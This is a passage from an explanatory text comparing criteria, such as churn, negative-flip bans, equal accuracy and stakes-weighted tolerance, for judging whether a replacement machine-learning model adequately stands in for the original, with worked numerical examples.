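| Weighted tolerance by stakes | depends on which answers change | tasks where some errors do far more harm than others |
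| Equal accuracy | passes | choosing a model for a task when nobody depends on the old one's answers |

To explain a single decision, the replacement only has to match the original's output on the input in question and on any altered versions that the explanation mentions. For example, if the explanation is that a loan applicant would have been approved with a higher income, both models have to refuse the actual application and approve the same application with the higher income. Even then, the replacement might reach those outputs in a different way.

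Comparing a replacement's churn with a retrained copy's is a poor test of whether the replacement represents one particular network. Another retrained copy would typically pass, even though its faults may differ from the original's. The test also becomes easier to pass as training becomes less stable. If retraining changed 40% of answers, a replacement could change 40% and still pass. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 20 changed answers between the replacement and the retrained copy could easily be chance, so the developer needs to decide in advance how large an excess to allow.

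A ban on negative flips protects users but does little for researchers, because it would still allow the other 110 changes in the example, all on questions that the original got wrong. It is also hard to comply with. When Bansal and colleagues penalised new errors during training, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance, but further increases in compatibility lowered performance more.

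They also define a milder version, which protects only the correct answers on inputs where a user trusts the model. If users always check the model's answers to 300 of the questions, and all 60 negative flips are among those, the replacement passes. A developer with many users may not know on which inputs each of them trusts the model, and would then have to protect every correct answer.

Equal accuracy is enough in the situation Rudin describes, where an institution discards the old model and explains each new decision using the model that made it. The institution should still check that the new model doesn't shift errors onto one group of people, because overall accuracy can stay the same when that happens.

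A weighted tolerance allows some changes but counts the harmful ones more heavily. Suppose some of the 1,000 questions are about drug doses. A developer might assign 20 points to each negative flip on a dose question and 1 point to every other negative flip, and reject any replacement with more than 100 points. If two of the 60 negative flips are on dose questions, the replacement passes with 98 points, but if three are, it fails with 117, even though churn and accuracy are the same in both cases. The developer has to choose the weights and the limit before seeing the results, because a small adjustment afterward could make either version pass.
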